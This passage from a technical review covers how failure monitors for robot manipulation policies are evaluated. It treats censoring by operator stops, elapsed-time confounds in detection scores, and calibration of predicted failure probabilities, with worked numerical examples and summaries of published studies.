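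Arkhangelskiy avoids the problem by giving hard failures a completion time of infinity, so they stay in the risk set and never succeed. In the 100-rollout example, the success hazards become 20/100, 40/80 and 10/40, and the estimated success probability is 1 − 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.70, which matches the 70 successes. Statisticians call these subdistribution hazards, and *Assessing the Calibration of Subdistribution Hazard Models in Discrete Time* (2020) covers how to check models built on them.

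Censoring makes the shortcut inexact because a lost item stays in the risk set even after the time limit would have ended its observation. This makes late successes look rarer than they are, though the effect is probably small in *PhAIL*, which has few hard failures. The time limit also introduces some bias because the items in a rollout share one time budget and their times are strongly correlated (0.66 to 0.71). A slow rollout leaves less time for its later items, so the slowest placements are the most likely to go unrecorded.

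A monitor can learn these hazards directly. Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026) do this in *SurvCF(t)* for engines and trucks, with a single event type. If a failure occurs in interval *t*, training rewards low hazards before *t* and a high one at *t*. If the record is censored, meaning it stops without a failure, training rewards low hazards up to the stop and leaves out later intervals. Karazian and colleagues warn that counting censored records as failures, or discarding them, biases the estimates.

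### Why operator stops are informative

Suppose an operator stops 10 of 100 rollouts before any failure, and 22 of the other 90 fail. There are three easy ways to compute a failure rate:

- count the stops as failures: 32/100 = 32 percent
- count them as successes: 22/100 = 22 percent
- drop them: 22/90 = 24.4 percent

Dropping the ten stopped rollouts assumes that they would have failed about as often as the rest. But operators stop a rollout when the grip looks loose or the arm is heading the wrong way, so these ten would probably have failed more often, and the true failure rate is probably above 24.4 percent.

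Even stops that have nothing to do with the robot's behaviour can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose successes take one minute, failures take three, and random interruptions end 10 percent of running rollouts each minute. The interruptions remove 10 percent of the successes but 27 percent of the failures. If failures were half of all rollouts, they would be only 45 percent of the finished ones. The hazard calculation corrects for this by counting each rollout in the risk set until it stops, but it can't correct for an operator who stops the rollouts that look worst.

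*Two Birds with One Network* (Aggarwal, Atan and colleagues, 2018) states the usual assumption for industrial equipment, that the end of observation carries no information about when a device would have failed. This is plausible for a machine still working when the study ends, but much less so for a robot arm that a worried operator has just switched off.

*Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) points out that treatment changes the outcomes used to train hospital risk scores, so the scores carry over badly when treatment habits change. Robot monitors can fail in the same way. If operators always catch loose grips in time and the log records "no drop", the monitor learns to rate loose grips as safe, and it will underestimate the risk of a drop in a warehouse where no operator is watching.

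A monitor can instead predict an event that the operator's stop doesn't hide. In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) built an alarm for off-road driving, where a person takes over before the vehicle rolls or gets stuck. Three annotators reviewed the video before each takeover and marked when continuing first looked unsafe, and the median of their times became the label. The model learns the hazard of that moment in each of eight intervals covering the next four seconds. Only 163 takeovers supplied positive examples, but all 39,480 frames contributed to training, most of them as periods before that moment.

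At five new sites, with every method tuned to ten false alarms an hour, the alarm detected 85 of 142 events, while the best of nine adapted baselines detected 26. The drawback is that the target is now a person's judgement. The annotators knew that a takeover had followed, and hazards the driver never noticed don't count as events.

### Weights and bounds

If the log records what the operator reacted to, the analyst can correct for the stops with inverse-probability-of-censoring weights. Each rollout that ran to its end is weighted by the inverse of its estimated probability of not being stopped, so it also represents similar rollouts that the operator stopped.

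Suppose that in the example above, 30 of the 100 rollouts began with a loose grip, and all ten stops came from that group. Of the 20 loose-grip rollouts that finished, 15 failed, and of the 70 with a firm grip, 7 failed. Because only 20 of the 30 loose-grip rollouts finished, each finished one gets a weight of 30/20, or 1.5. The estimated failure rate is then (15 × 1.5 + 7)/100, or 29.5 percent, compared with 24.4 percent if the stopped rollouts are dropped.

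The method makes three assumptions. First, among rollouts that look alike in the log, stops must be unrelated to what would have happened without them. If the operator stops a rollout because of a crack in the cup that the log doesn't record, the weights won't correct for it. Second, every kind of rollout must have some chance of finishing. If the operator stops every rollout with a loose grip, no finished rollout can represent the stopped ones. Third, the estimated probabilities must be right. When the operator reacts to events during the rollout, the analyst has to estimate the chance of a stop in each interval, then multiply together the chances of getting through each interval without one.

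*Data mining for censored time-to-event data* (2014) found that ignoring censoring gave badly miscalibrated predictions of heart disease. It used weights that assume the censoring time is independent of the event, and suggested modelling censoring from the risk factors where that assumption fails. The weights can also make results unstable, because a rollout with a 2 percent chance of finishing would count as 50 rollouts. Leete, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning for Right Censored Data*, note that small probabilities in the denominator produce large variance, and that capping the weights generally adds bias.

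Even without these assumptions, we know that the failure rate for these 100 rollouts is between 22 and 32 percent. It is 22 percent if all ten stopped rollouts would have succeeded and 32 percent if all ten would have failed.

The same approach works for the monitor's error rates. Suppose the monitor raised alarms on 18 of the 22 observed failures, 7 of the 68 successes and 9 of the 10 stopped rollouts. Suppose also that none of these alarms triggered a stop.

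| Measure | Finished rollouts only | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| PPV | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The ten operator stops barely affect the true positive rate, but they leave the positive predictive value very uncertain because 9 of the 34 alarms have no known outcome. The false-alarm rate could also be twice the rate measured on the finished rollouts. Reporting only the middle estimate hides this uncertainty.

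### Failed attempts cut short on a real robot

A stop can damage a monitor's data even when everyone agrees that the attempt had failed. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with MIND, a monitor that reads a policy's internal activations. Its inputs come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features. MIND keeps the features that reliably match a concept such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and a logistic model computes a failure score from their recent activity. Training treats steps from the failure onset onwards as failing and successful attempts as normal.

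In simulation, MIND separated failures from successes well for two of three policies. For OpenVLA, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 on three sets of tasks. For π₀.₅, its AUROC was 0.991, against 0.988 for a monitor that used the full activations, and it caught 99 percent of failures with false alarms on 3 percent of successes. For the third policy, LingBot-VLA, the AUROC was only 0.58 for lifting a pot and 0.72 for pressing a bell. Ahmed and colleagues scored the LingBot-VLA attempts only on their opening frames, so that MIND could not detect failures from an attempt's length, and 58 of the 91 pot failures happened after those frames.

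A real arm running π₀.₅ failed 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot and lid on a stove and 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. Operators stopped the failing attempts about two seconds after the failure began, so only 9 to 14 percent of the frames in a failed attempt came after that point. In the simulated OpenVLA failures, which ran to the step limit, the figure was 64 to 66 percent.

| Monitor on the real robot | Stove: AUROC (95% interval) | Cups: AUROC (95% interval) |
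|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.74 (0.45–0.93) | 0.61 (0.32–0.85) |
| MIND, main version | 0.70 (0.44–0.95) | 0.60 (0.33–0.86) |
| MIND, best variant | 0.84 (0.64–1.00) | 0.70 (0.49–0.90) |

Only the best variant on the stove task is clearly better than chance. It caught 8 of the 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator's stop, and raised one false alarm in eight successes. Ahmed and colleagues fixed all the variants before fitting but compared them on the same 19 attempts, so the best one's score of 0.84 is probably somewhat too high. On the cups, the best variant caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned to recognise.

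Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the short records limit the real-robot monitor, and that more attempts of the same kind would not help. When they drew random subsets of the OpenVLA data with the same small numbers of failures and successes as on the real robot, the median AUROC was still 0.86 to 1.00. They also refitted the real-robot monitors on 6, 10 or 14 attempts and found no improvement with more attempts.

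There is good evidence that sample size does not explain the difference between the two settings, but weaker evidence that the early stops do. The settings also differ in policy, robot, camera and task, and the simulated failures can be easier for a monitor to detect because they last longer. Cutting off the simulated failures two seconds after onset and refitting would test the early-stop explanation directly.

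Letting every failed attempt run to the limit would mostly add frames from after the failure, such as the cup lying on the table, so it isn't an obvious remedy either. The early stops may also have prevented some recoveries, since a policy can sometimes regrasp a lid it has let slip.

### Alarms that change the outcome

The problem gets worse when the monitor triggers the stops. Suppose a live monitor watches 1,000 rollouts and stops 120 of them. Of the other 880, 40 fail and are missed failures, and the remaining 840 are true negatives. But the team can't count true and false positives, because it can't observe how the 120 stopped rollouts would have ended.

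If *x* of the 120 stopped rollouts would have failed, the TPR is *x*/(*x* + 40). The TPR could be anywhere from 0 to 0.75, the FPR from 0 to 0.125, and the PPV from 0 to 1. A monitor that stops robots at random could produce the same log as one whose alarms are all correct.

Counting every stopped rollout as a failure gives a PPV of 100 percent by construction. Retraining on those labels trains the next monitor to repeat the old one's alarms, including the false ones. Labelling the stops as safe is worse, because the next monitor then learns to ignore the signs that triggered correct alarms. If the alarm brings help instead of a stop, a later success doesn't prove the alarm false, since the help may have prevented a failure.

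In simulation, a team can save the state at the alarm and continue the rollout from there both with and without the response. On a real robot, the team has two main options.

In silent running, the monitor records its alarms but sends them to neither the robot nor the operator, so every rollout continues as if there were no monitor. Kang and Seo tested their alarm this way, leaving the driving commands unchanged. Each rollout's alarms can then be compared with its outcome, except when people stop the rollout for their own reasons. Hiding the alarms from the operator matters because an operator who sees one will be quicker to stop the robot.

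Silent running exposes the robot and its surroundings to every failure the monitor could have prevented. It is acceptable only where the robot would be safe enough without a monitor, for example if it handles soft objects inside a cage, with force limits and a separate emergency stop. A site that relies on the alarms for safety therefore can't simply switch them off to test them.

The second option is to keep the monitor live but withhold a random share of its alarms. Suppose the system ignores each of the 120 alarms with probability 0.2, and 24 rollouts continue as a result. If 18 of them fail, each stands for five alarms, so about 90 of the 120 alarms were correct. The estimated PPV is 0.75, and the TPR is 90/(90 + 40), or about 0.69. This is the same weighting as for operator stops, but it has a large advantage here because the team set the probability itself and doesn't have to guess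 why some rollouts continued.

Withholding only some of the alarms let 18 failures through, whereas running the monitor silently would have let through about 90. However, it gives a less precise estimate of the PPV. With 18 failures in 24 rollouts, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.90. A smaller probability of withholding each alarm would be safer but would need many more rollouts.

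Before the first alarm in a rollout takes effect, the system should decide at random whether to ignore all alarms in that rollout. If it instead decides separately at each alarm, ignoring each with probability 0.5, a rollout with five alarms has only a 3 percent chance of continuing uninterrupted. The probability of ignoring alarms can depend on the danger, say 0.5 for towels and 0.05 for glassware, provided the log records the probability used.

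Where a failure could injure someone, the probability of withholding an alarm should be zero. The data then contain no information about what those alarms prevented, and no weighting can recover it, so the estimates apply only to alarms that the team was willing to withhold. The independent emergency stop must still work when an alarm is withheld, and each time someone uses it, that rollout is censored again.

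### Checking predictions when outcomes compete

Statisticians have worked out how to test predictions of this kind, mostly for hospitals. The closest match to a robot monitor is in *Validation of discrete time‐to‐event prediction models in the presence of competing risks* by Heyard, Timsit and Held (2019), who predicted, day by day, whether patients on ventilators would develop pneumonia from a particular bacterium. Taking a patient off the ventilator ends that risk, much as putting the cup down ends the risk of dropping it, so it is a competing outcome, as are death and pneumonia from other bacteria.

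They measure discrimination separately for each outcome and each day. The AUC for a given day is the probability that a patient who develops the pneumonia that day had a higher predicted risk than a patient still on the ventilator who does not. Because both patients are compared on the same day, a model that uses only the day to predict risk scores exactly 0.5.

To check calibration, they sort the predicted hazards into groups and compare each group's average with the observed frequency. They also compute a prediction error, the average squared difference between the predicted cumulative incidence by a given time and the outcome (1 if the event had occurred by then, 0 if not). When some outcomes are censored, the AUC and the prediction error need censoring weights.

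In their test data, only 24 of 534 intensive-care stays ended in the pneumonia of interest. With so few cases, the overall discrimination score for that outcome was uncertain, at about 0.58 with an interval from 0.41 to 0.76. A robot team that splits its failures into drops, collisions and missed grasps will likewise have few cases of each type.

Heyard and colleagues also note that computing cumulative incidence from the start requires each patient's measurements on later days, even after the patient has left the ventilator. They carried the last values forward to fill the gap. The problem matters more for robots, because once a robot has put the cup down, there are no later images of the cup in its gripper, and repeating the last image would be a poor substitute. Predicting only from the current step, for rollouts still running, reduces the problem.

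*Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* (Austin, Putter and colleagues, 2022) extends calibration plots to competing outcomes and provides an index that averages the gap between predicted and observed risk. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) shows that calibration scores for a single event type do not carry over to competing outcomes, and offers replacements. It also proves that a method can pass the paper's main test in large samples while giving every case the same prediction, provided it correctly estimates the population's incidence. A monitor could therefore pass without distinguishing one rollout from another, so evaluation also needs a measure of discrimination.

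Researchers have not applied survival methods to monitors for manipulation policies. The problem statements of *SAFE*, Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Podolinsky and colleagues include success and failure but not a censored outcome. This omission matters little in a simulator with a fixed step limit and no operator, because every rollout reaches a defined end. When an operator can stop a real robot, however, someone using only two labels must decide how each interrupted rollout would have ended. The two robotics studies that do use survival methods have other aims. Arkhangelskiy compares the speed and reliability of policies, and Kang and Seo predict a driver's judgement.

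## How elapsed time alone can look like failure prediction

In most test sets, a rollout stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed rollout runs until the time limit. A rollout that is still running after most successes have finished is therefore probably a failure. A rule that raises an alarm after a fixed number of steps can pick out the failures without using camera images, joint positions or planned actions.

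In an appendix to *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues pointed out that elapsed time alone can look like failure prediction. The LIBERO simulator stops at success and runs every failure to the maximum length, so a detector that only counted steps would make no mistakes. Real monitors can benefit too, because the usual scoring rule counts an alarm at any step, and a monitor's score has more chances to cross the threshold in a longer rollout. In November 2026, Li and colleagues published EgoOddball, an audit of how much accuracy a monitor could gain from elapsed time.

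### The most a clock can score

Suppose a clock raises an alarm once a rollout has lasted more than τ steps. Let *F*_S(τ) be the share of successful rollouts that have ended by step τ, and *F*_F(τ) the same share for failed rollouts. The clock alarms on exactly the rollouts that last longer than τ, so

TPR = 1 − *F*_F(τ) and FPR = 1 − *F*_S(τ).

The clock's balanced accuracy is therefore

½[1 − *F*_F(τ) + *F*_S(τ)].

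Only the gap *F*_S(τ) − *F*_F(τ) depends on τ. Li and colleagues call its largest value *D*⁺, which is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The best balanced accuracy that any clock can reach is therefore ½(1 + *D*⁺). This maximum is 0.5 if successes and failures last equally long (*D*⁺ = 0) and 1 if every success ends before any failure does (*D*⁺ = 1).

For example, suppose 90 percent of successes end by step 60, while the remaining successes and all the failures run to step 100. At step 60 the gap is 0.90 − 0 = 0.90, so the ceiling is ½(1 + 0.90) = 0.95. A clock that flags every episode still running after step 60 flags all the failures and 10 percent of the successes. If the slow successes had finished by step 80, a clock set to step 80 would flag all the failures and none of the successes.

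Anyone with the rollout lengths and outcomes can compute the ceiling before running a monitor. The ceiling relies on hindsight, because it uses the value of τ that works best on the test rollouts themselves. A clock used in deployment must set τ from earlier rollouts and may do much worse.

### What the audit found

To test such a clock, Li and colleagues used the number of elapsed steps as the score and kept FIPER's windows, calibration data and threshold rules. They ran FIPER's released code on its five tasks and reproduced the published accuracies to within 0.05. The table gives balanced accuracies.

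| Task | Successes / failures | FIPER | Clock | Ceiling for any clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 255 / 145 | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.759 |
| Stacking | 315 / 485 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.992 |
| PushT | 102 / 198 | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.995 |
| Pretzel | 10 / 10 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.900 |
| PushChair | 10 / 10 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The clearest case is PushT, the task with the T-shaped block, where every failure lasted until the 38-step limit. The 95 percent interval for the clock's lead over FIPER is 0.21 to 0.31.

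On PushT, a clock that only counts steps caught 100 percent of failures, and FIPER caught 98 percent. The clock raised false alarms on 6 percent of successes and FIPER on 56 percent. Although this result doesn't support the conclusion that FIPER only tracks elapsed time, FIPER's balanced accuracy of 0.712 on these rollouts is no evidence that it can predict failure from the scene, since the clock does better.

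On Stacking, the clock scored 0.500 because its threshold, set from successful calibration rollouts, was so late that it never raised an alarm. A threshold at the 95th percentile of those rollouts' lengths would have raised alarms on 99.0 percent of failures and 3.5 percent of successes.

Li and colleagues also computed the ceiling for 25 released sets of rollouts from FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. The evidence is narrower than it looks, because 14 of the 21 sets are versions of PushT and two are the chair task, possibly with the same rollouts, but the 21 still cover seven different tasks or benchmarks. In the other four sets, many or all of the successes also ran to the time limit. In one of these, a real-robot set from SAFE, every rollout lasted exactly 50 steps, so the ceiling was 0.50.

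The chair task shows the same effect on a real robot. In Sentinel's 20 attempts, successes lasted 12 to 24 steps and failures 40 to 84. Under Sentinel's threshold rule, the clock raised its first alarms at step 24, caught all ten failures and gave two false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. One version of STAC scored 0.85, and GPT-4o scored 0.95, catching nine failures with no false alarms. Each score differs from the clock's by 0.05, which is the effect of a single attempt when there are only 20.

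### Changing only the stopping rule

These comparisons involve different policies, tasks and thresholds. To isolate the effect of the stopping rule, Li and colleagues ran GR00T N1.7, an open general-purpose robot policy, on four simulated tasks. They fixed the analysis plan before collecting 816 new rollouts, of which 316 succeeded and 500 failed. Every rollout ran for its task's full time limit, even after a success.

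They then scored the clock twice on the same rollouts, so the robot's behaviour was identical in both cases. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when the rollouts were kept at full length. It rose to 0.965 when they cut each successful rollout at the moment of success, an increase of 0.465 (95 percent interval 0.446 to 0.481).

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the arithmetic nearly guarantees this result. Every failure runs to the limit, so the clock flags them all. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of success lengths, so it should flag about 5 percent of successes (it flagged 7 percent). The only unknown was whether successes would end well before the limit. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism well, but it doesn't measure how much any particular monitor relies on time.

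### From near-perfect to chance on LIBERO

A separate group, Li, Tan and colleagues, encountered the problem in their own data while studying how a VLA responds to reworded instructions. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, their October 2026 paper, reports tests of four signals as failure detectors. The policy was OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA that plans eight actions at a time, and the tests used a LIBERO suite of ten tasks.

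Successful rollouts took a median of 13 replans and failed ones 28. The number of replans alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. The four detectors also did very well when the researchers used each rollout's highest score at any point. The researchers then recomputed the scores from the first five replans, which every rollout completed.

| Signal | AUROC, whole rollout | AUROC, first five replans |
|---|---|---|
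| Disagreement between plans for reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Disagreement between plans for slightly altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Disagreement between plans after adding noise to the network's activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Mismatch between the old plan and the new one | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Scoring a rollout by its highest value favours long rollouts even if the values are pure noise. If a failure gets 28 random numbers and a success gets 13, the largest of the 41 belongs to the failure with probability 28/41, so this meaningless score has an AUROC of 0.68. Adding up positive values favours long rollouts even more.

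The second column is much weaker evidence than the first. Only 14 of the 500 rollouts failed, and every interval for the five-replan scores contains 0.5. Li, Tan and colleagues describe this as a lack of statistical power and do not conclude that the detectors are useless. Five replans also cover only the first 40 actions, and many of the failures may have begun later.

The same effect is relevant to Liu and colleagues' comparison on LIBERO-10, where SAFE was most accurate when its alarms came near the end of failed rollouts. If their successful rollouts stopped early, as LIBERO's normally do, a monitor that used only elapsed time could have reached an accuracy of 1.0 with alarms just as late.

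### Removing the advantage of longer rollouts

For its main simulation results, SAFE cuts every rollout in a task to the length of that task's shortest rollout, so a step counter gives them all the same score. Li and colleagues tested a simple score, based on the least likely token in the policy's output, on SAFE's released LIBERO rollouts. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 on whole rollouts to 0.63 after the cut.

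The drawback is that a single quick success sets the scoring window for the whole task. On four of FIPER's tasks, the shortest rollout covered only 16 to 24 percent of the maximum length. The test then measures early prediction and leaves out anything the monitor would have detected later. Ahmed and colleagues had this problem with LingBot-VLA, where most of the pot failures came after the opening frames they scored.

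A team that collects its own data can avoid cutting rollouts short by letting them all run for the same time, as Gu and colleagues did on their real Franka arm. This takes more robot time, and the team must also decide how to count alarms raised after a success. If the robot puts the cup on the shelf at step 60 and then keeps moving, an alarm at step 90 counts as false, even though the monitor is no longer needed by then.

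Even when all rollouts of a task have the same length, a clock that scores them by elapsed time can appear to predict failure if the evaluation pools several tasks. Suppose an easy task has 10 failures in 100 rollouts and is cut off at step 20, while a hard task has 50 failures in 100 rollouts and is cut off at step 40. The clock's score is 20 for every easy rollout and 40 for every hard one, so it can't distinguish failures from successes within either task. Pooling the tasks gives 60 failures and 140 successes, or 8,400 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure has the higher score in 50 × 90 = 4,500 pairs, and the scores tie in 3,400. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700)/8,400, or 0.74.

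In SAFE's LIBERO rollouts, elapsed time alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.587 after the cut. Using only the task's failure rate, estimated from other rollouts, gave 0.843. A monitor could therefore get a good pooled AUROC by recognising which task the robot is doing, without detecting any signs of failure.

Computing the AUROC for each task and averaging the results solves this, but some tasks will have too few successes or failures to include. Only seven of the ten LIBERO tasks had at least five of each. Balancing the outcomes within each task also works. If half the rollouts in every task fail, a score that is constant within each task has a pooled AUROC of exactly 0.5.

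An evaluator can test a monitor later in the rollout by using risk sets, as in the hazard calculations above. The evaluator picks a time *L*, keeps only the rollouts in one task that last longer than *L*, and checks whether the monitor's output up to *L* separates those that will fail from those that will succeed. At *L*, all of these rollouts have run equally long, so a predictor that uses only elapsed time has a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5.

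Li and colleagues did this at a quarter, half and three-quarters of each task's longest rollout, and reported a result only if at least five eventual successes and five eventual failures were still running. At the quarter mark, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 on Sorting and 0.601 on Stacking, both better than chance. On PushT, it was no better than chance at any of the three marks, with a value of 0.533 and an interval from 0.48 to 0.59 at the quarter mark. On the chair task, only four eventual successes were still running at the quarter mark, so they reported no result.

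Risk sets can reveal a late signal that the five-replan cut would miss. Li, Tan and colleagues used them on a harder version of their suite, with a distracting mug in the scene and 51 failures in 500 rollouts. For the first seven replans, only the disagreement between reworded instructions was informative, with an AUROC of about 0.6. By around the twelfth replan, two of the other signals had higher AUROCs, at 0.70 to 0.79.

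The successes left in a late risk set are the slow ones. On PushT, 98 of the 102 successes were still running at the quarter mark, but only 13 were still running at the three-quarter mark, along with all 198 failures. Those 13 may include attempts in which the robot hesitated or had to correct a bad push, so they are probably harder to distinguish from failures than ordinary successes are. On Sorting, many failures had also ended by the three-quarter mark. AUROC can therefore rise from an early risk set to a late one because the signal has grown stronger, or only because different rollouts are left.

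This matters when a team uses the results to choose a monitor. On Sorting, Li and colleagues ranked five monitor scores and the clock by balanced accuracy, first over whole rollouts and then at the quarter mark. Between the two rankings, 14 of the 15 pairs swapped order. Without the clock, the interval for the five monitor scores included zero reversals. When they used each method to choose a monitor on half the data and tested the choice on the other half, risk sets did no better than cutting every rollout to the shortest length. The simpler method may be enough for comparing early performance.

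**Penalising late alarms.** Römer and colleagues had a related concern when designing FIPER's evaluation. A monitor can usually be accurate if it waits until the last step to decide, and it can get a perfect detection time by raising an alarm at the first step of every rollout. They therefore proposed a measure that combines accuracy with speed, which Li and colleagues call time-weighted accuracy (TWA). TWA is balanced accuracy, except that a detected failure earns 1 − *d* instead of 1, where *d* is the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the maximum rollout length. A missed failure earns 0.

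In the earlier example, the clock that raises an alarm at step 60 of 100 scores 0.4 on each failure and raises no false alarm on 90 percent of successes. Its TWA is (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65, while its balanced accuracy is 0.95. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a TWA of 0.5, as does one that raises an alarm at the start of every rollout.

When the clock's threshold came from calibration data, its TWA was not significantly higher than FIPER's on any of the five tasks, and it was clearly lower on Stacking (0.500 against 0.617) and Pretzel (0.498 against 0.676). Li and colleagues had named this in advance as a possible result in FIPER's favour.

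TWA doesn't protect against every time-based rule. A clock that alarmed at the best step for the test rollouts could score 0.646 on Stacking and 0.570 on PushT, both slightly higher than FIPER's scores. Nobody could deploy that clock, because choosing its step requires the test data. But TWA also penalizes clocks only mildly when successes are quick compared with the time limit. If every success ended by step 20 of 100, a clock that alarmed at step 20 would score 0.90. On the chair task, the calibrated clock scored 0.833 and FIPER scored 0.836.

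Another weakness is that the penalty runs from the start of the rollout, not from the failure onset. If a cup slips without warning at step 80 of 100, a monitor that reacts immediately scores only 0.2. A monitor that raised a baseless alarm at step 5 would score 0.95, although similar alarms on successful rollouts would lower its score there. Where onset labels exist, lead time is a better measure of whether the alarm was early enough.

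A team can address this problem by adding elapsed steps as one more score, like the clock in the FIPER table, with the same calibration data and threshold rule as the monitor, and reporting the two sets of results side by side. This requires no new rollouts and shows how much apparent predictive performance the stopping rule alone can produce under the team's own procedure.

However, comparing a monitor with a clock can mislead in both directions. A clock may score poorly only because its threshold is unsuitable, as Stacking shows, which is a good reason to report the ceiling as well. Nor does a high clock score, like the one on PushT, reveal how the monitor works. The clock's score also depends on when it can raise an alarm. On the chair task, its TWA was 0.757 when it could raise an alarm every four steps, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.745. When Li and colleagues let it raise alarms only when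 GPT-4o was queried, its TWA fell to 0.643. Neither difference from GPT-4o was statistically clear.

### Why a monitor may still use the time

Li and colleagues accept that elapsed time is legitimate online information. The robot's computer can count steps while the task is running, so using elapsed time does not leak the answer as using the final length of the rollout would. An operator is also right to worry about an attempt that has taken twice as long as usual. ActProbe already uses elapsed time as an input.

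The reply justifies using a clock, but not crediting a camera-based monitor with the clock's accuracy. A timeout takes almost no effort to install. A monitor that needs dozens of sampled plans or access to the policy's activations is worth using only if it adds something, such as an earlier alarm, fewer false alarms, or the detection of failures that elapsed time doesn't reveal.

A clock also depends on a success test to end the successful rollouts. In a simulator, this test can use the exact positions of the objects to stop the rollout as soon as the task is done. On a real robot without a reliable success test, finished rollouts would keep running and the clock would raise alarms on them too. Some of the clock's apparent skill therefore comes from the success test, and a site without one can't expect the same results.

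The GR00T rollouts show that a monitor can have a lower AUROC than elapsed time alone and still be informative. Li and colleagues scored how far each camera image was from images of successful attempts. Over whole rollouts that stopped at success, this score had an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 1.000 for elapsed time. Among rollouts still running at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks, elapsed time was no better than chance, while the image score had AUROCs of 0.731, 0.759 and 0.682. The robot's position and actions may provide some of the same information. When Li and colleagues later tested frozen monitors on new rollouts, images added little beyond position and actions.

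## Calibrated probabilities and calibrated alarm thresholds

Roboticists call a monitor "calibrated" in two senses, and a monitor can meet either one without the other. Its probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the rollouts it gives a 20 percent risk of failure do fail. Its alarm threshold is calibrated if it is set to keep false alarms below a target, such as 5 percent of successful rollouts.

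Suppose a monitor assigns a 10 percent failure risk to 500 rollouts, of which 50 would fail, and a 60 percent risk to another 500, of which 300 would fail. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if the robot stops whenever the risk exceeds 50 percent, it interrupts 200 of the 650 rollouts that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 31 percent.

In practice, monitors often have a calibrated alarm threshold without a calibrated probability. The summed score of the simpler probe in *SAFE* can approach 30 after 30 steps, so it can't be read as a probability. A threshold on that sum can still limit false alarms to 5 percent. A threshold on the square of the sum could do the same, because squaring leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

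### Checking the probabilities

Analysts usually check calibration with a reliability curve. They group rollouts into bins by predicted risk and plot each bin's failure rate against its average prediction. A calibrated monitor's points lie close to the diagonal, but they scatter widely when the bins are small. If 2 of the 10 rollouts in a bin fail, for example, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 3 to 56 percent.

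Fitting one smooth curve to all the rollouts makes better use of a small sample. The standard choice is a logistic regression on the log odds of the predicted risk *p*:

logit Pr(failure) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Perfect calibration gives an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Analysts often refit the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, and a negative intercept then means the predicted risks are too high overall.

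If the monitor above instead outputs 90 percent for the risky rollouts, 60 percent of which still fail, it is overconfident, and the fit gives a slope of 0.59 and an intercept of −0.90. Platt scaling uses this kind of fit to correct predictions. It learns *a* and *b* on held-out rollouts and replaces each prediction with the value on the fitted curve, which here changes 90 percent to 60 and leaves 10 percent alone. If the slope is positive, the rollouts keep the same order, so Platt scaling can't raise the AUROC.

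The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Lower is better. If η(*p*) is the true failure rate among rollouts with prediction *p*, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(*p* − η(*p*))²] + E[η(*p*)(1 − η(*p*))].

The calibration part, on the left, is the squared gap between predicted and true failure rates. The other part is the uncertainty remaining within each group of rollouts with the same prediction. It shrinks as the monitor sorts rollouts into groups that nearly always fail or nearly always succeed.

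| Predictions for the 1,000 rollouts | Calibration part | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.045 | 0.165 | 0.210 |
| 35% for every rollout | 0 | 0.228 | 0.228 |

The forecast in the last row is the overall failure rate, repeated a thousand times. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a forecast is perfectly calibrated. However, it is useless for deciding which rollout to stop. The overconfident monitor has a better Brier score, and Platt scaling can correct its overconfidence.

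Many papers instead report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a bin's mean prediction and its failure rate, weighted by the number of rollouts in the bin. The overconfident monitor has an ECE of 0.15 and the useless constant forecast has an ECE of 0, so someone choosing by ECE alone would pick the constant forecast.

ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, because it averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed failure rates, so chance gaps in different bins can't cancel. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor gives each of 100 rollouts a risk close to 20 percent, and the analyst uses ten bins of ten. The expected ECE is about 0.10, all of it due to chance. A real-robot test with a few dozen rollouts can therefore show a large calibration error even for a well-calibrated monitor.

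### Are a policy's own probabilities good enough?

Some VLAs choose each movement as a set of discrete tokens and assign a probability to every possible token. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) examines how well these probabilities match task success. Before the robot first moved, Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treated the average as the predicted chance of success. They tested four VLAs on four LIBERO task suites and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three suites, running 500 simulated rollouts for each of the 22 combinations of model and suite.

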